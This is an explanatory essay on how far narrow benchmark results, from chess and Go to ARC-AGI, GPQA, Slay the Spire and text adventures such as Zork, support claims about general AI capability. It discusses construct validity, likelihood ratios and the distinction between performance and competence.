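# Narrow benchmark results as evidence about general AI capability

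## What a narrow benchmark win is and how it is used in argument

A narrow benchmark tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system on one small family of tasks, such as a single game or one type of puzzle. People cite results on such tests in disputes about general capability, the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including kinds for which nobody prepared the system. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that most people use to mean a machine that can do, or learn to do, roughly whatever a person can. People have drawn broad conclusions from narrow results since about the beginning of computer chess, with some concluding from a win that AGI is close and others concluding from a failure that the machine cannot reason at all.

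### What goes into one result

Slay the Spire is a computer card game in which the player fights up through a tower while adding cards to a deck. The research group Epoch AI has built a benchmark from the game and its sequel. Chen (2026) reported in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the leading models won more than 90% of their games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, leading models could barely beat the game.

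The players here are language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and they answer a written prompt with more text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers or actions. In this one, the tasks are games at a given difficulty, and the score is the share of games the model wins. Judging whether 20% is good requires a baseline, which is the system, method or group of people the result is compared with. Chen uses the models of a few months earlier as the baseline. Practised human players would be another, and the result might look worse against them.

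Newcomers tend to overlook the harness, the software that a model that reads and writes text needs to play the game. The harness describes the cards and monsters to the model, offers it the legal moves and carries out the one it picks. It also determines how much of the earlier play the model can see. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The finding is only that a particular model won a certain share of games in a specific harness at a specific setting, and any claim beyond that is an inference.

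### Two arguments and their missing premises

Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, start from the puzzle games on LinkedIn, which inform quick players that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. Few people believe this about themselves for long. The same reasoning about machines gets a better reception, perhaps because its middle step usually goes unstated. Written out, the argument from a win runs:

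1. The system wins at X.
2. Nothing could win at X without general ability, or something near it.
3. Therefore general ability is here, or near.

And the argument from a failure:

1. The system fails at X.
2. Anything with general ability would succeed at X.
3. Therefore the system has no general ability.

The two middle premises are logically independent, so a person may accept one and reject the other. The premise about failure is fairly plausible for a puzzle that every child can solve, but the premise about winning is not. Both are false for championship chess, because a machine with no general ability can win, as the history below shows, and almost everyone would lose to the world champion, though no one doubts that people have general intelligence.

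Laboratories mostly argue from wins. On 10 March 2026, ten years after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go, the company's head wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that the match had signalled that the techniques for tackling real scientific problems were now at hand, and that the breakthrough still informs the company's work towards AGI. Microsoft made a more direct claim in January 2021, announcing a milestone "toward general AI" after its language model DeBERTa narrowly passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight English-comprehension tasks. SuperGLUE is wider than one game, but eight kinds of short reading exercise are still a small part of what people do. Some such claims draw on more than a single test. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,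 suggested in September 2026 that the new GPT-6 Astra might mark the arrival of AGI, and the briefing covered many kinds of work.

Sceptics prefer to cite failures. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes a series of puzzle benchmarks that are easy for people but at first hard for machines. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) explains the poor scores of plain language models on the first benchmark by saying that such models "cannot generalize to never-seen-before tasks". This is a sweeping claim about ability, and the evidence it gives there is one family of coloured-grid puzzles. The paper also argues that even the newest reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fall short of AGI because they reason well only where they have plenty of domain knowledge. It also introduced a set of unfamiliar games on which the best systems at the time scored below 1%.

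By September Astra had cleared those games almost completely in one of two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, noting that the foundation had warned at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI. This is consistent, because success at a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. But a failure then counts fully for the sceptic while a win counts only in part for the other side, which is fair only if the sceptic announces it beforehand, as the foundation did. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that outside researchers and benchmark makers also had doubts about how Astra achieved its scores, which they attributed to heavy prompt optimisation.

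An obvious way for a laboratory to answer a poor result is to point to successes elsewhere. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when an earlier model did badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) contrasted the low score with a longstanding mathematical conjecture that the model had solved, and then attributed the score to the harness.

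People who track and forecast AI progress often treat a benchmark score as one point on a curve. The main news in Chen's report is how quickly AI improved, from barely winning to winning nine games in ten within months, and the report's title limits the question to Slay the Spire. A reader who concludes from these figures that AI in general is improving that quickly has added a premise that needs its own evidence.

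### Chess and Go

For much of the twentieth century, it seemed reasonable to think that only a general intelligence could win at chess. The clearest statement of this view is in Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter speculated that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. Programs that strong would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might decline a game because chess bored it and it would rather discuss poetry.

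The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that in 1978 the International Master David Levy won a ten-year-old bet that no computer would beat him at chess, and that in 1984 a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree whether a machine would ever defeat the best human player. In 1989 two machines from Carnegie Mellon University, Hitech and Deep Thought, each beat a respected grandmaster. IBM began its own programme late that year, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

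Deep Blue searched some 200 million positions a second on chips built to generate chess moves. It rated each position with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, which weighed factors such as pawn structure and the safety of the king. The machine had no way to take a question about anything else, even draughts. Davis thought that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent and might ask to talk about poetry instead. He added that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him in 1979 as well. Hofstadter had changed his own view by February 1996, when Deep Blue won the opening game of an earlier match. He called that game a watershed, but one that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent.

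People mistook chess skill in machines for a sign of general ability because it had been a decent sign among people. A person who plays chess superbly has had to learn, concentrate, plan and recover from errors, and can use those capacities on other things. People had no other way to become that good at chess, but engineers found another way to build machines that were.

Go then took over this role from chess. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so searching the way Deep Blue did was hopeless, and many thought that strong play required something like intuition. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, recall that the field had long considered Go a grand challenge for game-playing machines. AlphaGo won in 2016, which Hassabis says was a decade earlier than many experts expected. It combined a neural network that proposed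 promising moves, a second network that estimated who was winning, and a search guided by both. The networks learned from records of human games and then from games the program played against itself.

AlphaGo differed from Deep Blue in that much of its skill came from learning rather than from a hand-tuned formula. It was still a specialised system, built for the task family on which it competed. Its input was a Go board, its output was a point on that board, and everything it had learned was about Go. The method did carry over to other games. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by a single procedure, though it needed a separate training run for each. This is why Hassabis's 2026 claim about techniques is easier to defend than a claim about the intelligence of the program that won in 2016.

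Deep Blue's win could be dismissed as evidence of general capability because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. That objection does not apply to the general language models that play the card game Slay the Spire. Their makers trained them for many uses and did not prepare them for this particular test, and the same model that plays the game can also write software. It is still an open question whether a model's win at the game indicates how good its software will be.

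### Chollet on skill and the acquisition of skill

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet, later a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a way of saying what Deep Blue and AlphaGo had lacked. Skill is how well a system does at a task. Intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks it did not anticipate. The argument has three premises:

1. Engineers can raise skill at any fixed task more or less as far as they like, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more practice at it.
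2. Skill that comes about in this way need not carry over to tasks for which nobody supplied either.
3. General intelligence is the capacity to cope with exactly those tasks.

A high score on a fixed task does not measure general intelligence without an account of the knowledge and practice behind it.

Chollet put the positive half of the idea into a formula. Leaving out some weights, for the value of each task and for the different courses of training a system might go through, it is this:

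intelligence = average over a range of tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the part of a task's solution that the training examples do not already contain. Priors are what the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning the task. Chollet measures all three with algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in a thing as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If two systems become equally good at a new game of a given difficulty, but one used ten times as much built-in knowledge and practice, that system's score is a tenth of the other's. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so researchers cannot calculate this score directly for a real system and have to use tests as a substitute.

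Chollet's own proxy was the first ARC benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles limit the prior knowledge needed by requiring only very basic notions, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside, and they limit experience by giving only a few examples.

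Chess and Go support the first two premises, so the dispute is about the third. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. One can take this doubt further by imagining a system that learned slowly and at enormous expense but can now do nearly every job competently. Chollet's formula would rate it low. An employer or a government would still have good reason to treat it as general, because its skills are broad. This seems to be the best reply to Chollet, though it does more to limit his definition than to help anyone who argues from a single win, since one narrow score does not show breadth either.

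*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separately warns that a definition so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at that class. The foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, supports this concern by explaining that a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of ARC-like tasks and then train on the results. This allows the practice that the design was meant to exclude. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt had never mentioned it.

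Other researchers now try to observe the learning directly. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play the same board game ten times and records how much they improve. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to gain substantially from the repetition. This improvement is closer to Chollet's quantity than a win rate is, but it is still measured on only one game.

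### Raji and colleagues on the museum of everything

Chollet hoped to build a better general test. Two years later, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no such test is possible. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* puppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms with rather arbitrary themes until he reaches a door marked "everything else", which leads outside.

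For Raji and colleagues a benchmark is a dataset, or several, together with a metric that boils performance down to a number, which a research community takes up as its shared means of comparing methods. Their argument, put as premises, is roughly as follows:

1. Every benchmark is a finite collection that particular people put together, in a particular setting and for particular reasons.
2. General ability has no boundary, and there is no principled list of its parts from which to choose.
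3. A collection can stand for a whole only if there is some account of how the one represents the other.

No benchmark can stand for general ability, and a community that treats one as if it did will mistake progress on the benchmark's tasks for progress in general ability. Critics describe this as a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. They also see a practical problem, because prestigious benchmarks steer research. Chess, for example, drew a generation of work towards methods that win at chess.

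The obvious reply is that finite samples often tell us about larger wholes, as a poll of a thousand voters does about millions. Bean and colleagues, who are critical of loose benchmarking, hold that combining several precisely defined benchmarks strengthens the evidence for broader claims. On this view, a model's success at games, proofs, contracts and circuit design tells us something about its general ability, even though the list is finite.

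Raji and colleagues can answer that a pollster has an electoral roll to draw from, but nobody has a list of all the tasks that call for intelligence. Researchers pick the tasks that are easy to score. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a benchmark as general ability itself, or who claims that a model has reached some percentage of it. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that a result is some evidence, to be weighed with other evidence, because evidence, such as a detective's clues, does not have to be a representative sample.

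## Stating the claim and weighing the evidence for it

A benchmark score can count as evidence only once there is a question to judge it against. Many disputes about AI go wrong early because nobody has written that question down. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. For example, if a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, they credit it with mathematical reasoning.

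### Five levels of claim

The same score can be used as evidence for several claims, some much broader than others. The table lists five, based on an invented result from the card game Slay the Spire. It also gives the premise each claim needs in addition to those needed by the claims before it.

| Level | Example | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This run | "The model won 45 of these 50 games in this harness." | The record and the scoring are correct. |
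| 2. These items | "It wins about nine games in ten at this setting." | The games were typical of the setting, and there were enough of them to rule out luck. |
| 3. This task family | "It is good at card games of this kind." | Other such games reward the same play, and nobody prepared the model for this one in particular. |
| 4. A named ability | "It can plan." | Winning takes planning, and the model plans well in other tasks too. |
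| 5. General capability | "It does well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones." | The model also has the many other abilities that those tasks need. |

Writers can broaden a claim about failure in the same way, from "the model lost these games" to "the model has no general ability". The broader claim needs premises that rule out other causes of the failure.

The step to the second level is mostly statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that are together sufficient for it: the test items are independent of the model (for instance, its makers did not train it on them), they are drawn independently from one source, and there are many of them. The score is then a good estimate of how the model would do on more items from that source, but the conditions do not cover items from other sources.

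A claim that goes beyond the benchmark needs other evidence, and sometimes that evidence supports only part of the claim. In the ImageNet benchmark, a program must choose which of 1,000 categories a photograph shows. When researchers collected new photographs by the same procedure, programs did about 11% to 14% worse on them but ranked in the same order. Tests on other image collections also found large drops and a stable ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as evidence that one program classifies images better than another, but they are much warier of using it to estimate what share of images in general a program will classify correctly.

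Claims that a model has a named ability often lack a definition of that ability as well as data. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from how it relates to the tasks that call for it, the abilities that go with it and the abilities that are separate from it. Psychologists call this web of relations a nomological network. In a leading theory of human abilities, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence or working out a syllogism, and people who reason well tend to have good working memory. To claim that a model reasons, one would need to test it on each of these tasks and show that its scores relate to scores on other tests as the theory predicts. Some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning tests but very badly on working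 memory tests, which does not fit the theory.

Freiesleben acknowledges that this theory is about people and may not suit language models, but he would still start from it because readers take such words in their human sense. This seems right. Someone who reads that a model can plan will expect it to manage both a house move and a card game, and whoever chose the word is responsible for that expectation.

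The last step in the table requires the largest inference. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which gives some reason to infer one ability from another. We can't simply assume that the same is true of language models.

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such an argument to a bridge with several spans, where one bad span can bring down the whole, an image they borrow from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The argument can also be weak when every step is fairly strong. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four steps up from the first level, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 41% sure that the whole argument holds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

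### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure that starts by asking whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a certain textbook. A construct is an abstract quality one can only infer, such as mathematical reasoning.

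The evidence a claim needs depends on how far the claim goes beyond what the test measured. If the claim is only about what the test measured, the most important checks are whether the items cover the subject (content validity) and whether the result holds in the other settings where people will apply it (external validity). A claim about a different criterion also needs evidence that the test score predicts that criterion (criterion validity). A claim about a construct needs the most evidence. The parts of the test should relate to each other as a theory of the ability says they should, and the score should agree with other tests of the same ability without tracking tests of unrelated ones. Salaudeen and colleagues also ask what happens when people act on the claim.

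Their main example is GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. They consider three claims that someone might base on a high score:

1. The system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three subjects.
2. It can answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields.
3. It has general reasoning abilities that carry over beyond current human specialisms.

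The first claim has decent support because experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than other people, though some topics may be missing. The claim about wider scientific question-answering would need evidence that GPQA scores predict results on, say, real graduate examinations, and Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The claim about general reasoning has the least support, because that paper neither compares GPQA scores with other tests of reasoning nor separates reasoning from subject knowledge and memory.

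GPQA still has some value. A test that is poor evidence of reasoning can be good evidence of something narrower, and its scores can be useful predictors even when nobody knows what ability they measure. If tutoring programs' olympiad scores reliably predicted their scores on textbook algebra, a teacher could use them to choose a program without a theory of mathematical reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues grade the support for each claim as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient. These grades are often all a reader needs, but they don't show how much a result should change an opinion the reader already holds.

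### How far one result should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has general ability, which is odds of 1 to 4. The system then wins at a game. A system with general ability would win with probability 0.9. A system without it would win with probability 0.6, because its makers might have prepared it specially. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the probability is 1.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 27%. If an investigation then rules out special preparation, the 0.6 might fall to 0.1. The ratio would then be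 9, and the same win would raise the probability from 20% to about 69%.

The same reasoning applies to failures. If the harness hides part of the game from the model, even a capable system would probably lose, so a loss is weaker evidence that the model lacks capability than it would be under fair conditions.

| Result | Probability if the system has general ability | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
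|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, special preparation possible | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Win, preparation ruled out | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| Failure, handicapped | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 16% |
| Failure, fair conditions | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 3% |

The handicapped failure barely changes this person's estimate, while the fair one leaves them nearly certain that the system lacks the ability. A single test can also be weak evidence in one direction and strong in the other. When special preparation is possible, a win raises the person's estimate only from 20% to 27%, but a failure would lower it to about 6%, because a system that fails despite such help probably lacks the ability (the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4).

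Arguments from wins usually go wrong because people ask how likely a generally capable system would be to win, but not how likely the win would be if the system were not generally capable (the second column of probabilities). They may also count the same evidence several times. Ten wins with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a probability of 20% to about 94%, but only if the wins were independent given each hypothesis. If the ten puzzles are all of one type and special preparation explains the first win, it also explains the other nine, which then add almost no evidence.

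Two people can agree on how strongly a result supports a claim about AGI and still disagree about the claim, because the likelihood ratio doesn't determine the probability each of them starts with. Someone who starts at 1% and accepts the ratio of 9 ends at about 8%.

People seldom state such figures before a result comes in. An exception is a public disagreement between two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their probabilities as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. A gold would therefore favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 2, or one "bit" of credit (a doubling of the odds). Failure to win gold by then would favour Christiano's view by 92 ÷ 84, or about an eighth of a bit. One reader objected that doubling the weight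 given to either man's view was far too strong when neither had studied the question closely, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed.

Christiano also wrote that success might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, again implying a ratio of 2. But another commenter, who had sat on the jury of a similar competition, pointed out that purpose-built solvers can do much of an olympiad. On the 2015 paper, such a program might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem, and its gold would be poor evidence about general ability. In 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level score by a general reasoning model, working without tools and within the human time limits. This ruled out a purpose-built solver as the explanation, making the result stronger evidence than a gold reported without those details.

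### Performance and competence

Special preparation and handicaps both create a gap between what a system does and what it can do. Cognitive scientists call the first performance and the second competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give two more cases: a student who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of nerves.

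A good benchmark result is misleading evidence of general capability when the system had another way to get the score, as the cheat and chess computers did. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we can infer broad competence from a single feat in people but not in machines. Checking a result therefore mostly means examining what the makers built into the system and what it was trained on.

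A failure is misleading when something unrelated to the ability caused it, so it helps to check the test itself for such causes. For example, babies stared longer, as if surprised, when psychologists showed them objects floating without support. This suggests that they know something about gravity and that clumsiness hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. Firestone describes a similar case in which image-recognition programs labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such a list tended to pick the programs' labels more often than chance would predict.

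Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons with people. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen later added a few examples to the models' prompt, they did as well as the people or better. Comparing the machine with an idealised person is also misleading. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and argues that critics of AI have examined the machine's score much more closely than the human one.

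Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to discount language models' successes, and seldom their failures. The same caution should apply to both. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as evidence of performance rather than competence. On that reading, a score, whether high or low, doesn't prove that a model has or lacks the competence. A general textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also warns against inferring the presence or absence of a capacity from a single test.

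### When the excuses run out

An obvious objection is that if every failure can be explained as a lapse of performance, the claim that a model is competent becomes untestable. Its defender can blame the prompt, then the lack of tools, then the limit on the length of the answer (an issue in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle), and so on.

The objection has a respectable philosophical basis in the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment tests a hypothesis only together with assumptions about the instruments and conditions, so when a prediction fails, logic alone does not settle which to give up. Freiesleben applies this to benchmarks and thinks we should often doubt the test first, because the design of AI benchmarks is still immature. This is a reasonable starting point, but as a standing rule it would let the defender blame the test for any unfavorable result.

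Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for excusing a model's failure. The obstacle must make performance worse, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability in question. They illustrate this with a study of grammar by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who compared asking a model which of two sentences is better English with checking which sentence the model treats as more probable. The second method often gave better results. Commenting on grammar is a different skill from following it, so a model's failure when asked directly can be excused.

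The second condition is harder to apply when people disagree about what an ability includes. In one set of puzzles, a model sees how a string of letters changes and must change another string in the same way. Models did well, but their scores fell when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the two concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Counting could be considered a separate ability, since plenty of analogies don't involve it, but one could also argue that the test was meant to measure whether models can apply a familiar relation in an unfamiliar order. Either way, anyone can test Webb and colleagues' explanation by giving models help with counting and nothing else.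 If it is correct, the scores should recover.

An excuse that makes such a prediction can turn out to be wrong. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract no longer explained much. Firestone draws a parallel with a test of nine image-recognition networks on whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network did not perform significantly above chance after a million. Neither limited eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels could explain this, and Firestone concluded that networks of that design differ deeply from people.

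A defender should name the obstacle, explain why coping with it is not part of the ability, and accept a new test without it. The best time to do this is before the first test, when nobody knows whom the conditions will favour. If the model fails again without the obstacle, that failure should count in full. People also tend to overestimate how much an accepted excuse helps. It cancels most of the evidence against the model but adds none in its favour. In the invented example, the probability was still slightly lower after the handicapped failure than before it.

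Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts that hype about AI does harm but argues that it is also harmful to understate what systems can do, even as a precaution against hype. One common way to understate it is to cite old failures as if they were current. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that small additions to a reading test could make the best programs of the day give wrong answers. On the harder of their two altered versions, the leading program they studied scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer program scored 69, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. In a sample of ten papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference, Bowman found a median gap of nearly three years between a model's release and the analysis.

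Bowman describes two harms. A company that can see its system working will not believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that it is biased. Governments and researchers also cannot prepare for powerful AI if they have been misled about how fast it is coming. Bowman offers no survey of companies to support the first point, though it is easy to believe. The second point has become stronger since then because progress has sped up. A sceptic who cited April's scores on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in October 2026 would have been using badly outdated evidence, because GPT-6 Astra had since succeeded on those games.

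Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. The last point matters because some researchers build test sets entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero no matter how capable it is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score provides no evidence about its capability.

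Bowman deliberately limits the rule to failures. Developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next model and fix its failures, so an old success is a better guide to current models than an old failure. This is a good reason to treat the two differently as they age, but it doesn't help with a success that came from special preparation, since the next model may well succeed in the same way.

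## Checking what the test measures, with text games as the example

Crediting a model with planning because it won a game assumes that winning requires planning. Whether it does is a question of construct validity. Text adventures are a good example because they involve many abilities at once and researchers have expected a lot of them as tests. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023), for instance, proposed putting a language model into such a game to investigate its "level of intelligence".

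### How a text game works

In a text game, the program prints a description of a scene, the player types a short command such as "get lamp", and the program prints what happens next. The parser, the part of the program that interprets commands, has a limited vocabulary. Some parsers treat "take lamp", "get lamp" and "pick up lamp" as the same command, and others accept only one wording. Most games award points as the player makes progress.

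One of the best-known text games is *Zork I*, which Infocom published in the 1980s. At one point the player comes to a dam with a bolt on its control panel. The player needs a wrench to turn the bolt, but must first activate the panel by pressing a button in a maintenance room. Finishing a game like this can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of commands.

Planning these steps in the right order is one way to open the dam. A model could also open it by remembering, dozens of turns later, where it had seen a wrench, or by pressing every button and noticing what changed. It might know which commands parsers usually accept, which a beginner wouldn't. Or it might have read a walkthrough, since complete solutions to the old games are widely available online. A high score could reflect any mixture of these, and they differ greatly in how much they help with other work. Knowing the solution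 to *Zork*, for example, doesn't help with office work the way a good memory does.

Low scores are ambiguous too. In ALFWorld, a set of household chores, the player can hold only one object at a time, and the program answers every failed command with "Nothing happens", whether the player mistyped it or tried something impossible. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the paper on a large benchmark of text games, reports that even the best models often picked up the wrong object and failed to infer that they had to put it down before taking the right one. The paper counts this as a failure to draw conclusions from experience, and it probably is one. But ALFWorld originally came with pictures that made up for the unhelpful replies, so the text-only version is harder than one would expect from the chores.

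### Four parts of construct validity

Psychologists divide construct validity into several parts, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies them to tests of language models. Four of these parts are especially useful for text games.

A planning test in which the player fetches one object after another would lack content validity, or coverage of the ability, because a player could do just as well without looking ahead. The scoring must also fit the ability. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) note in *TextQuests* that old adventure games often award points for exploration or repeat play. One game, *The Witness*, has as many as 30 endings, so points can be a poor measure of progress through the main story.

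Convergent validity means that scores on a test agree with scores on other tests of the same ability. A model that plans well in text games should also do well at other planning tasks, such as arranging a delivery round. Scores do not always agree even between text games. In Microsoft's score table for TALES, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1 scored about the same on a set of cooking games (97.8% and 95.3%) but very differently on the ALFWorld chores (28.3% and 83.3%).

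Discriminant validity means that the score does not simply track some other ability. Cui and colleagues checked this with a version of Simon Says, in which the model receives a list of commands at the start and only has to type them in order. Scores on this exercise had a correlation of 0.83 with progress in the real games, where 1 would be perfect. Cui and colleagues treat the exercise as an entrance test, because a model that cannot follow a list of instructions has no hope of doing well in a long game. But copying out a list takes no planning, so the game scores may also reflect planning less than they appear to. Squaring the correlation gives 0.69, so a simple prediction from Simon Says scores would account for about two thirds of the variation in game progress between models. This doesn't prove that the games measure only instruction-following, since the models ranged from very small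 to very large and the large ones tend to be better at most things.

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. Text games would have it if models that scored higher were later better at, for example, tracing a fault in an unfamiliar computer system, which also requires trying things and remembering the results. Phan and colleagues call their games an effective proxy for testing AI agents (models that take many steps towards a goal), but they do not compare the scores with performance on any task outside the games.

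### Jericho, TALES and TextQuests

Jericho, from 2020, is a collection of several dozen text adventures written for people, with software that lets programs play them. Many early players were programs that learned by trial and error. English allows too many commands for this to work, so researchers gave their programs templates with blanks to fill in. Language models usually don't need templates because they were trained on so much English. The same games therefore test something different now, because producing a sensible command is no longer a large part of the problem.

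TALES, released in April 2025, combines 54 Jericho games with 68 simpler ones from four other collections. The model gets a short prompt telling it to finish the game with the highest score, and has 100 steps. The last column gives the best score by any model in Microsoft's table.

| Collection | What the player does | Games | Steps in an average walkthrough | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Cooks from a recipe | 10 | 14 | 100% |
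| TextWorldExpress | Plays similar games with a stricter parser | 16 | 33 | 95.8% |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores | 12 | 6 | 88.3% |
| ScienceWorld | Does school science tasks | 30 | 42 | 93.1% |
| Jericho | Plays adventures written for people | 54 | 87 | 16.1% |

According to Cui and colleagues, even a perfect player could earn only 57% of the points in Jericho within 100 steps, so the Jericho score is more fairly read as 16 out of 57. That is still very low next to the other four figures.

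The top overall score in Microsoft's table is 58.7%, for OpenAI's o3. That average weights every game equally, so Jericho accounts for 44% of the weight. If each of the five collections counted equally, the same results would average about 78%. Neither way of averaging is wrong, but a claim that o3 is "59% of the way" to reasoning well mostly reflects how many games of each kind the designers included.

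TextQuests followed in July 2025. It consists of 25 Infocom games and gives models no outside tools, unlike public demonstrations of models playing Pokémon. The model sees the full record of its play and has 500 steps. Phan and colleagues replaced the games' own points with checkpoints that a player must pass to finish, and the score is the percentage passed. Each model plays once with only the game's original printed materials and once with Infocom's official hint booklets as well. The booklets give a series of often cryptic hints for each puzzle rather than a walkthrough.

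| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |

No model finished any game without hints. More steps helped only a little. With 800 steps, GPT-5 reached 41.2% without hints and 74.7% with them.

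The software saves the game after every command, and the model can return to any earlier point, as human players often do. This raised the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10 percentage points. It also changes what the test measures, because a model can do well by trying things and going back, whereas it would have to think ahead in a game without saves. The feature is probably worth keeping in a test of exploration, though someone interested in planning might want to switch it off.

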